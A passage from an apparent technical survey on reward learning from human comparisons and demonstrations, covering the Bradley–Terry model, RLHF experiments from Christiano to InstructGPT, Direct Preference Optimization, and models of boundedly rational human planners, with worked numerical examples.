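3. A neural network, the reward model, predicts a reward for every step of both clips. Training adjusts it so that the clip the person picked tends to have the larger total.

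The policy then trains on the updated rewards and produces new clips. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the Hopper could do repeated backflips and land upright each time.

Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and averaged their outputs. They showed people the pairs on which these models disagreed most, although in some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

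### What one choice does to the rewards

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 5.0 over one clip and 3.5 over the other. With β fixed at 1, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that the person picks the first clip:

1 / (1 + exp(−(5.0 − 3.5))) = 0.82

Chess ratings work the same way, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that an answer is random, which lowers the preference probability from 0.82 to 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.05 = 0.79.

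The loss for this pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the person's choice. It is 0.24 if the person picks the first clip and 1.54 if they pick the second. Training changes the network's weights to lower the total loss over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

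Surprising choices have more influence than expected ones. In the plain formula, the size of the gradient on the gap between the two totals is one minus the predicted probability of the choice. If the first clip has a predicted probability of 0.82, picking it widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.18, while picking the second clip narrows the gap with a gradient of size 0.82.

The 10% allowance matters most when someone presses the wrong key. If the totals differ by 10, the plain formula gives the worse clip about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, so a slip changes the learned rewards almost as much as any single choice can. With the allowance, that chance never falls below 5%, and the slip has almost no effect. This protects the reward model from occasional accidents, but not from a habit like Alice's visits to the doughnut shop.

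Every number in the calculation comes from running the network on the steps in the two clips. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used the same formula with clips of 25 steps, so interpreting one choice took 50 predictions and a little arithmetic. One pass through the largest set, which had 6,800 comparisons, needs 340,000 predictions, while the policy took 50 million steps in each game.

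Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) note in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that most IRL algorithms solve a complete reinforcement learning problem at every iteration. In these games, that could mean repeating the 50 million steps each time the learner adjusted the reward.

Reinforcement learning still matters because the policy it trains affects which clips people see, but the learner doesn't need that policy to interpret their comparisons. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

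### How well it worked

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the true rewards from the learner. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then spent an average of three to five seconds on each comparison. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

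With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in all the robot tasks. The Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons from people. The agent learned a lot in most of them, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of reinforcement learning trained on the true score. Random exploration rarely leads to overtaking another car, and the human judges rewarded any progress towards it.

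The experiments also included a simulated judge that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On most of the Atari games, people's comparisons worked about as well as the simulated judge's or slightly worse, and often matched the results from 40% fewer simulated comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human error, disagreement between contractors and uneven working hours might explain the difference. Human error reduced performance modestly in these tasks. But Pong gives people few opportunities for temptation or wishful thinking, so this is weak evidence about how well the method handles systematic bias.

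### The reasons the researchers gave

Christiano and colleagues listed four requirements for their method. It should work for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, let non-experts teach, scale to large problems, and use little human feedback. They presented the work as part of a trend towards scaling up reward learning, citing guided cost learning and adversarial imitation as examples.

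The main cost concern in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" was human time. A reinforcement learning system may need thousands of hours of experience, and having people score all of it would be too expensive. The paper estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already similar, there was little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons much further. Human time also determined the length of the clips, since people needed a moment to understand any clip and very short ones wasted their attention.

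The four requirements mention neither biased planners nor non-identifiability, though people involved had thought about these issues. Christiano had written about the problem at length, and Owain Evans, who had modelled the restaurant-goers, read a draft. The paper does mention one harmless ambiguity. Adding a constant to every reward leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the program shifts the average reward to zero.

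Christiano and colleagues come closest to the earlier work in a footnote. Their formula treats people as indifferent to when things happen within a clip, and they write that discounting, or "inferring the human's discount function", would also be reasonable. Discounting would have required very little extra computation, because the learner only has to divide each reward by a number before adding it up. Suppose one clip brings a reward of 6 at its third step and another brings 4 at its first. With a plain sum, the formula predicts that people choose the first clip 88% of the time. For a judge who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per step, the first clip is worth 6/3 = 2 and the second is still worth 4, so the predicted share choosing the first clip drops to 12%.

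Planning with hyperbolic discounting took a lot of computation because the planner had to work out what its future selves would do. Judging a finished clip requires no such prediction, so computation can't explain why the method ignores discounting. The short length of the clips can explain it, because someone with k = 1 per day would discount a reward at the end of a two-second clip by only about 0.002%.

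So the reasons for using comparisons were mostly practical and concerned what people can demonstrate, what they can judge and how long it takes them. Inference needed less computation as a side effect of the new kind of data. This fits the explanation based on limited resources better than the one based on non-identifiability, as long as resources include human labour as well as computation.

Comparisons may also avoid some biases that a learner would otherwise have to model. With k = 2, Alice gives in at the corner because the doughnuts are one block away. If someone asks her on Sunday which of two evenings she would prefer later in the week, both meals are far off. At a distance of about 100 steps, the café is worth 6/205 = 0.029 and the doughnuts 4/203 = 0.020, so she chooses the café. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality would then rank the two meals correctly. But asking in advance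 wouldn't help with a smoker who doesn't believe that smoking is harmful.

### Demonstrations become comparisons too

Ibarz and colleagues addressed two weaknesses of the method. People's comparisons convey only a few hundred bits of information an hour, and a policy that explores at random may never do anything worth comparing. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game where rewards are rare, comparisons alone led to no progress. Ibarz and colleagues therefore first trained the policy to imitate an expert player, then improved it using comparisons.

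In one version, demonstrations also trained the reward model. The program paired clips of the policy's play, taken just after imitation training, with random clips of the expert's play, and automatically labeled the expert's clip as the winner. This treats a demonstration as a choice between two clips rather than among every trajectory the expert could have produced. The method therefore doesn't need a model of how the expert plans, only the assumption that the expert plays better than its imitator.

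Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Adding comparisons beat pure imitation in most of the nine games, and in two of them the agent surpassed human performance, which an agent that only imitates can't do by much. The exception was Private Eye, where comparisons badly hurt performance unless the program also used the automatic pairs.

Most of these experiments used a simulated judge. When Ibarz and colleagues used human judges, they told them to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. That instruction is a better fit for a model that adds up rewards than for one based on regret.

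### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Jeon and colleagues extended this way of thinking to almost everything a person might do in front of a robot. Their formalism, called reward-rational choice, needs a set of options and a grounding function, ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour:

P(person chooses c) ∝ exp(β · expected return of ψ(c))

The grounding function is necessary because a reward function scores trajectories, and a sentence or the press of a button isn't a trajectory.

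| Feedback | The person's options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on the screen | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | Itself |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping where it is or carrying on |
| Praise or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did or what the person expected it to do |
| A spoken instruction | All the instructions the robot might hear | Any trajectory that obeys the instruction |
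| A hand-written reward function | All the functions the designer might have written | The behaviour each one produces in training |

Suppose a robot is unsure whether Alice minds it crossing her rug. Carrying on would return 2 if she doesn't mind and −3 if she does, while stopping returns 0. With β = 1, she would switch the robot off 12% of the time if she doesn't mind and 95% if she does. If the robot initially considers the two equally likely and she switches it off, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she minds to 89%.

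The formalism lets the learner combine evidence from a demonstration, a correction and a switch-off simply by multiplying their probabilities. The learner can also choose which kind of feedback to request. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful once the robot had a rough estimate of the reward.

Interpreting some of the feedback in the table still requires planning. For a hand-written reward function, the learner must work out what behaviour each alternative function would have produced. But this is the robot's planning, and engineers know how the robot plans. The formula uses only β to describe the person's reasoning. The options and the grounding represent the differences between kinds of feedback, so a new kind doesn't need a new theory of human error.

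Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the learner may be wrong about which options the person considered. They also warn that a robot with a misspecified model of the human may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

### From clips to whole answers

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the method to text. A 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 wrote four continuations of a passage, and a person picked the best one. The reward model gave each continuation a score, and the softmax rule turned the four scores into probabilities. For example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give the first continuation a 61% chance of being picked.

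A policy that only chased this score would drift into strange text that the reward model had never seen. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for departing from the original language model:

reward for answer y to prompt x = r(x, y) − λ · ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π is the policy being trained and π_ref is the original model. The papers write β for λ, but that β is unrelated to the rationality parameter. If the policy becomes ten times as likely as the original model to write an answer, the penalty for that answer is 2.3λ.

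With 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the new model's text to the original's 88% of the time when the goal was a cheerful tone and 86% when it was vivid description. Summarising was less successful. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The contractors rated this highly, possibly because some of them checked a summary's accuracy by looking for copied text. If so, the contractors' shortcut had become part of the reward, which is expected when the formula treats every consistent tendency as a preference.

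*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) dealt with labellers' errors by training the labellers. The researchers gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their agreement with the researchers, which was 77%, compared with 73% among the researchers themselves. This approach tries to remove bias from the data so that the choice model can stay simple. It requires researchers to know what a good result looks like, which is easier for a summary than for a city.

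Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to copy human summaries. Some of the gain came from writing longer summaries. After correcting for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained the same way to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

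*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the reward model scores each answer only once to compute the loss for all 36 pairs. The difference between two scores represents the log odds that a labeller prefers one answer to the other, as in the clip experiments. In 85% of comparisons, labellers preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3 when both had 175 billion parameters. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

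### No human actions left to explain

In the summarisation experiments, the reward model scored only complete summaries. Ouyang and colleagues likewise describe their set-up as a bandit environment, in which the system receives a prompt, gives one answer, gets one reward and stops. The policy still writes the answer piece by piece, and reinforcement learning training has to determine which pieces helped. But the person makes a single choice between finished answers, so the two versions of Boltzmann rationality agree.

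A model of hyperbolic planning doesn't apply when a labeller compares answers, because the labeller isn't carrying out a plan. There is no route along which temptations could divert them, or from which to infer false beliefs about which shops are open. Labellers can still hold false beliefs, but these affect how they judge an answer.

Ouyang and colleagues collected human demonstrations, which were answers that contractors wrote to about 13,000 prompts. They trained the language model to imitate these answers before using any comparisons. Because they didn't infer a reward function from the answers, they didn't need a theory of how the contractors wrote them.

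Someone still had to work out what the customers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to do their best to infer the intention behind each prompt and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, but recognised that a labeller might misread what a customer meant. Baker and colleagues and Evans and colleagues had tried to simulate this task of inferring a person's goals from limited and sometimes clumsy behaviour. In InstructGPT, the labellers do much of it themselves, and the reward model learns from their conclusions.

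The labellers agreed about 73% of the time. If they all shared one reward function and every pair were equally difficult, each would have picked the better answer about 84% of the time. But they might also disagree because they want different things, and the Bradley–Terry model treats that disagreement as noise too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling many people's comparisons produces a single score that depends on whom the researchers asked and how they combined the answers, rather than a neutral human preference.

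### Dropping the reward model but keeping the choice model

By 2023, reinforcement learning was the most awkward part of RLHF. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) described RLHF as complex and often unstable, and said it took a lot of computation to train several models and keep sampling text from one of them. Their method removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning.

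The derivation starts from the objective that RLHF already used, which is to maximise the reward minus the penalty for leaving the original model. The best possible policy for this objective has a known form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, and estimating it is expensive. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the equation to express the reward in terms of the policy:

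r(x, y) = λ · ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ · ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ · [ln(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − ln(π(B) / π_ref(B))]))

Everything on the right side of the formula is a probability that a language model can compute directly. Training adjusts the policy until the formula predicts people's choices as well as possible, using the same loss as before. Guided cost learning had to estimate a similar sum from samples produced by a robot. Chelsea Finn, who led that work, also co-wrote this paper.

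Suppose the original model is equally likely to write A or B, people prefer A 82% of the time, and λ = 0.5. The reward gap is about 1.5, so the trained policy's log probabilities of A and B must differ by 1.5/0.5 = 3, which makes it about 20 times as likely to write A as B. With λ = 0.1, it would be more than three million times as likely. A moderate preference among the judges can therefore become near certainty in the policy, whether or not the judges are right.

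Rafailov and colleagues tested their method on language models with up to 6 billion parameters and found that it matched or outperformed standard RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue. They also dealt with an ambiguity in the reward. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, so the learner doesn't need to know that amount.

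The proof assumes that the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model or a close variant that handles rankings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the method inherits the problem of combining judgements from people who want different things, because it does not specify whose preferences should count. The change saved a great deal of computation in training the policy, but little in interpreting a person's choice, which by this time already required almost none.

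Rafailov and colleagues illustrate why imitation isn't enough with a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should learn that people believe it, but shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers. Comparisons can help because they mark some answers as worse, which is the information missing from Christiano's imaginary table of everything a human would do. But they help only if the judges recognize the misconception. If 70% of the judges choose the answer that contains it, the Bradley–Terry model scores that answer 0.85 higher than the correct one, the same error as in the example of Alice's doughnuts.

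### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, the chipmaker NVIDIA was still using the same formula. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 82,000 pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model was a 72-billion-parameter language model with an extra layer that output a single score. The formula for turning scores into choices had no adjustable parameters, not even β.

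Larger reward models used their extra capacity to represent what people want. On a standard test of reward models, the score rose from 92.0 for a model with 7 billion parameters to 95.2 for the largest one, and smaller models scored answers more on style than on quality. A larger network can thus correct some errors that look like human bias but come from the reward model itself, though it can't correct a preference for style that the labellers really have.

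Some of the pairs didn't record a human choice. To make a bad answer that still looked good, Wang and colleagues gave a strong language model a slightly off-topic version of the prompt and paired its answer with a relevant one from a weaker model. They also left mathematics and competitive programming out of this stage, because programs that check answers directly give more reliable rewards and remove the need to model a human judge.

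*From Approximation to Emergence* calls the Bradley–Terry model a local approximation that is "useful because it gives a simple loss". Recent criticism of the model is mostly about how little information each comparison provides. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a label records which answer was preferred but not why, so a reward model that cannot reason tends to learn superficial patterns.

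One alternative is a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it judges. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), also from NVIDIA, cites evidence that such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry ones and are harder for a policy to exploit. By March 2026, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* had switched to a generative reward model that reads two answers, considers their strengths and weaknesses, gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. NVIDIA's old and new reward models learned partly from the same human judgements.

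## 2018 to 2026: cheaper models of imperfect planners

Reward models trained on comparisons don't need to simulate anyone's plans. But a robot watching someone look for a key sees only actions, and some researchers kept building explicit models of how people plan badly. Their work helps test the explanation based on computation, which predicts that models of biased planners should come back into use once someone makes them faster.

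### Thinking no further ahead than the person

Bayesian inverse planning usually works out the best action in every state, for every possible goal, before it looks at any behaviour. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, consider this intractable for all but the simplest problems. They start from the fact that people don't plan everything in advance. Team member Vikash Mansinghka said in an MIT CSAIL article, *Building machines that better understand human goals*, that to infer someone's goals, "you don't need to think further ahead than they do".

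The modelled person plans with A*, a search algorithm that explores states in order of estimated total cost. That cost is the cost of reaching the state plus a rough guess at the cost of getting from there to the goal. Two changes make the search fallible. First, the best-looking state is only the most likely to come next:

P(explore state s next) ∝ exp(−estimated total cost through s / γ)

This is the Boltzmann rule again, with γ setting the amount of noise, but the noise affects the search rather than the action. Second, the search stops after a random number of states, 38 on average with the paper's settings. The person follows the partial plan found so far and searches again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

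The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps a set of guesses called particles. Each particle contains a possible goal and a partial plan that the person may be following.

1. The algorithm creates ten particles for each possible goal.
2. When a new observation arrives, it extends only the plans that have run out, using the same limited search.
3. It gives more weight to particles whose predictions match the observation.
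4. When a few particles hold most of the weight, it replaces unlikely ones with copies of likely ones.

One test world is a maze where each key disappears after opening one door. An agent that wants the blue gem uses its first key on the nearest door, then finds a second locked door behind it. An optimal planner would have collected two more keys first. The algorithm can model the mistake as a search that stopped too early, and it correctly infers that the agent wants the blue gem.

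Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the algorithm with two versions of Bayesian IRL. The ordinary version planned by sampling states at random. The other sampled states from the paths it was about to observe, which a real observer couldn't do. The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the behaviour, and the average computing time per step.

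| World | Goals | States | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Ordinary Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.16 s | 86%, 0.12 s |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | About 10⁵ | 74%, 0.86 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | About 10⁵ | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | About 10³⁰ | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

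In the taxi world, which is small enough to solve completely, the older method was faster and more accurate. In the other three, the new algorithm was 15 to 180 times faster, and ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than chance in two of them.

Modelling a limited planner accounts for less of the speedup than the comparison suggests. A* with a good estimate of the remaining distance is a much better search method than random sampling, even for a perfect planner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used A* to generate the optimal behaviour in their tests. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of a better search from the benefit of stopping it early.

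The algorithm also worked fairly well on real people, whose planning methods were unknown. Five people each produced 30 trajectories, and the algorithm ranked their true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time with the blocks.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two more kinds of mistake. The agent may temporarily pursue a garbled version of its goal, such as stacking blocks to spell "paer" when it means "pear", or it may slip and take an action it didn't plan. In one maze, the agent wastes a key and can no longer reach the red gem. The 18 people who watched recognised at once that it wanted the red gem. A Boltzmann model assigned more probability to the yellow gem, because that was now the only one the agent could reach without a key.

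Across all 16 mazes, the full model's inferences correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87, the highest of the models tested. Models that allowed only for slips did slightly better when slips were the only mistakes. Adding more kinds of mistakes to a planner can therefore make inference a little worse when those mistakes don't occur.

### Inferring how long someone thought

Suppose Alice goes to the café when the route is obvious. From another starting point the route is just as short but runs through a maze of alleys, and she settles for doughnuts. The return from each meal is the same from both starting points, so the Boltzmann rule predicts the same choices. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) uses a similar example to argue for modelling the effort of finding a good plan.

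They give each person a hidden budget, b, which is the number of steps for which the person's planning algorithm runs:

P(action a in state s) = Σ over b of P(b) · π_b(a | s)

Here π_b is the policy the planner produces if it is stopped after b steps. The learner adjusts the reward function and the distribution of budgets together to make the observed actions as probable as possible.

Running the planner separately for every budget from 1 to 20 steps would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 planning steps. But many planners are "anytime" algorithms, which can be stopped at any step and still return a usable answer. With one of these, the learner can get all 20 policies from a single 20-step run by recording the planner's answer after each step.

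The first test used simulated agents in a maze with five exits, each worth an unknown amount. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The budget model predicted 44% of their next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly, and Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the inferred rewards. The agents followed exactly the planning algorithm that the model assumed, so the conditions were ideal.

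The advantage almost disappeared with real people. In a game where one player describes a colour and the other picks it from three options, the budget is the number of rounds of "what will they think I mean?" reasoning. When players were grouped by skill, the budget model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time and the Boltzmann model 83.9%. When games were grouped by difficulty, the budget model scored 82.7% and the Boltzmann model 83.5%. A listener that took every description literally scored 83.3%.

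In chess, the budget model predicted 44.17% of moves when players were grouped by rating. The rival model, which used the same kind of tree search but varied how strongly the search relied on a network trained to imitate human moves, predicted 43.77%. That network alone predicted 42.06%. The inferred budgets made sense, since they rose with a player's rating and with the time available. However, everyone in the data wanted to win, and Jacob and colleagues had already trained the function that evaluates positions, so the experiment inferred how long people thought with their goal already known.

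### Good plans for the wrong world

People can also plan well but fail because they are wrong about what their actions do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) models a person as Boltzmann-rational but calculating Q-values with a mistaken model of the world, T. The learner tries to infer T from the person's actions.

Solving a planning problem for every candidate T would bring back the inner loop. Reddy and colleagues instead train T and the Q-values at the same time. For each state and action, they define an error:

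δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − the expected value, according to T, of R + γV(s′)

V is the value of the next state, again calculated from Q. The error is zero when the Q-values are correct for the world the person imagines. Training then minimises this sum:

−ln P(observed actions, given Q) + (ρ/2) · the sum of all δ²

The constant ρ sets the weight on inconsistency between Q and T. The two become consistent gradually, so the method doesn't have to run a planner to completion for each T. Guided cost learning saved computation similarly, by improving the costs and the policy together, but Reddy and colleagues did so while modeling a person whose mistakes were systematic.

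The method needs training tasks with known rewards, preferably several. With only one task, the learner can explain anything the person does by supposing that the person expects every action to lead straight to the goal. More tasks make this explanation harder to sustain, because the same belief must also explain the person's actions when the goal is elsewhere.

Reddy and colleagues tested IRL on simulated people who mixed up the direction buttons in a grid of 49 squares. Standard IRL failed to learn what these people wanted, but it succeeded after Reddy and colleagues learned the mix-up from tasks with known goals and gave it to the algorithm. A method that tried to learn rewards and beliefs simultaneously beat random guessing but did much worse than IRL with the learned mix-up, a result they support by citing Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. A grid this small needs little computation,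 so the poor result is better evidence that behavior alone can't identify both rewards and beliefs than that learning both takes too much computation.

The team also studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players' actions fitted a slower version of the game better than the real one. A program then used the slower version to work out where a player expected each action to take the craft, and chose the action that would bring it closest to that point in the real game. With this help, people crashed significantly less and landed successfully more often.

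That result doesn't establish that the program found the players' true beliefs, because the assisted craft moved 30% more slowly on average, which might make the game easier for anyone. The program also never inferred a reward function for the human players, since it needed only the next position they were aiming for.

### People who are still learning

All these models assume that the person's abilities stay the same. Suppose instead that Alice has just moved to the neighbourhood and is still learning which meal she prefers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what an observer can infer from her choices without seeing how much she enjoys each meal. It considers two assumptions about her progress.

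One assumption is that Alice has "no regret". Her regret is the total reward she has missed by not always choosing the better place, and "no regret" means that her average regret per evening shrinks towards zero. The observer can then predict that she prefers whatever she chose last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who acts on this prediction misses at most 1 more in total than Alice does, because the observer copies her choices one evening late.

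However, the observer can't learn how strong Alice's preference is. If she always picks the café, she has no regret whether she finds doughnuts equally good or worthless. The paper proves that, under this assumption, no algorithm can guarantee that the average error in the estimated rewards will shrink.

The other assumption is that Alice follows the Boltzmann rule using her current estimates of the rewards, which gradually become accurate. The observer counts her choices and treats the proportions as Boltzmann probabilities. Her early mistakes distort these proportions, but less so as the evenings accumulate. If the total error in her estimates after T evenings grows like √T, the observer's total error grows roughly like √(T ln T), so its average per evening still falls towards zero. This method requires the observer to know β and Alice to try every option at least once.

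Neither assumption covers a permanent bias. If the café is worth 1 more to Alice than doughnuts but she gives in to doughnuts on 70% of evenings, she loses an average of 0.7 per evening forever and never meets the no-regret condition. Counting her choices would again give the wrong answer, that the café is worth 0.85 less. The paper has proofs but no experiments, and it acknowledges that perfect Boltzmann behaviour would require perfect estimates of value.

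### Networks and language models in place of planners

A neural network that already acts well can serve as a fast substitute for a planner. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, used one to model drivers who overlook things. Their driver pays attention to a set of objects, C, and acts as if nothing else were on the road:

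P(C) ∝ exp(value of driving with C in mind − number of objects in C + bias towards C)

A driver from southern California, for instance, may have a bias towards ignoring ice. To simulate a driver, the program hides from the trained network whatever objects the driver ignores and records what the network does. One network can therefore imitate every pattern of inattention without retraining. This works because the bias changes only what the driver sees. Hiding objects would not reproduce hyperbolic discounting, which changes how a driver weighs the future.

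Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on ten traffic scenes from recordings by Waymo, a self-driving car company. Given the drivers' rewards and about 12 minutes of driving from each driver, it reliably recovered three attention biases in 215 simulated drivers. In a smaller grid world, the team also gave standard IRL the true rewards and let it add bonuses for driving on ice. Standard IRL's best explanation of an inattentive driver was a noisy driver who sometimes missed the destination.

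They also offer a reason why the field assumed people were approximately optimal. In their account, the assumption is false in fundamental ways but supports scalable algorithms that make general predictions, and nobody had an equally general and scalable psychological theory of how people depart from it.

Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, removed another restriction, the fixed list of goals. A vision-language model is given one to three demonstrations and writes short Python programs describing what the person might have intended, such as putting the utensils in the pot upright, in order of size. A planner then scores each program by how sensible the demonstrations would have been if it were correct, using graphics processors to calculate many possible movements at once. The score also depends on what the person could have done instead, because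 a detour suggests an intermediate goal only if there was a more direct route. The language model uses the scores to revise its programs.

On a real robot arm, the method identified the intention in three of four tidying tasks from a single demonstration. The behaviour it planned for new scenes achieved the person's goal 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, success after three demonstrations fell to 10%. The method models the person as Boltzmann-rational both in choosing a strategy and in carrying it out, with no systematic bias. In this case, faster hardware brought planning back into the inference, but the simple rationality assumption remained.

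Other methods use a language model in place of the planner. *AutoToM* (2025) uses one to suggest what a person might believe or want and to estimate the probabilities for Bayes' rule. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), a language model with up to 405 billion parameters scores how likely each action is under each possible goal and belief. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person build something that they see from different sides. A language model predicts what the person would do for each candidate design, which avoids computing an optimal policy for each one.

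A language model may reproduce human mistakes that nobody has described as biases. But its assumptions about rationality are implicit in its predictions, which makes them harder to inspect than β or a search budget.

### What the faster methods still need

| Work | Known in advance | Largest test | What the method infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Rules of the world, type of planner, list of goals | 20 goals, about 10³⁰ states | A goal from the list |
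| Alanqary and colleagues | The same, plus the kinds of mistake | 5 goals | A goal from the list |
| Jacob and colleagues | Type of planner, rules of the maze or game | Chess | Budgets, plus rewards for five exits in the maze |
| Reddy and colleagues | Real physics, rewards in training tasks | A game with seven physics settings | Beliefs, then rewards in a 49-square grid |
| *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* | That the person improves, and β for the stronger result | Proofs only | The best action, or relative values |
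| Banerjee and colleagues | Rewards, driving simulator, three possible biases | Ten traffic scenes | The strength of each bias |
| Zandonati and colleagues | Planner, symbolic description of the scene | Four robot tasks | An open-ended goal program |

Stopping a search early takes less computation than finishing it, so an imperfect planner can be easier to simulate than a perfect one. Hyperbolic discounting, by contrast, multiplied the computation for each plan by 10.5 in the earlier example. The need to save computation therefore explains the omission of some biases better than others, and it can't justify ignoring limited foresight in worlds where a short search is easy to run.

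Even a short search needs a program that can generate the next state. The mazes and blocks came with written rules, and the driving experiments had a simulator. The robot arm of 2016 had no model of what happens when a plate touches a rack, so a short search would not have helped it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* traces guided cost learning to a similar difficulty. Because the inner loop was intractable in large continuous worlds, Levine and Koltun used local approximations in 2012, and later work used sampling.

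Reducing the computation needed for planning has also done little to help infer rewards and biases together. Most of these methods choose from a list of goals or start with known rewards. The maze with five exits is the main exception, but there the learning algorithm was given the type of planner in advance.

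## 2021 to 2026: what the simple assumption gets wrong, and attempts to repair it

Most reward learners of the 2020s kept the Boltzmann rule, although psychologists had documented systematic human errors for decades. The harm depends on how much a wrong model of the person distorts the inferred reward. Steinhardt and Evans had illustrated this danger in 2017. From 2021, other researchers tried to measure the distortion, while a separate group questioned whether people comparing clips add up rewards at all.

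### Which errors a learner can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a learner with unlimited data but the wrong model of how a person acts still finds a good enough reward function. The learner picks a reward function under which the modelled person would act exactly as the real person does. They prove that this reward function is good enough only if the real person acts as the modelled person would with a harmlessly altered version of the real person's reward function.

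Whether a wrong assumption is harmless depends on how the inferred reward will be used. A strict standard requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. The two may then differ only in potential shaping, a positive scale factor, and how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes. A wrong β meets this standard because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward.

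A looser standard requires agreement only about which policies are best. The same result implies that the Boltzmann model then tolerates any pattern of mistakes, provided the best action in each state is also the person's most frequent one. If Alice prefers the café by 1 but gives in to doughnuts on 40% of evenings, the learner infers a gap of 0.41, which is too small but has the right sign, so the model still meets the standard. If she gives in on 70% of evenings, the model fails because the learner infers that she prefers doughnuts.

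Both standards apply to a single environment. If the café moved half a block further away, the true gap would shrink to 0.5 and the inferred gap would drop just below zero. The learner would then send the first Alice to the wrong shop.

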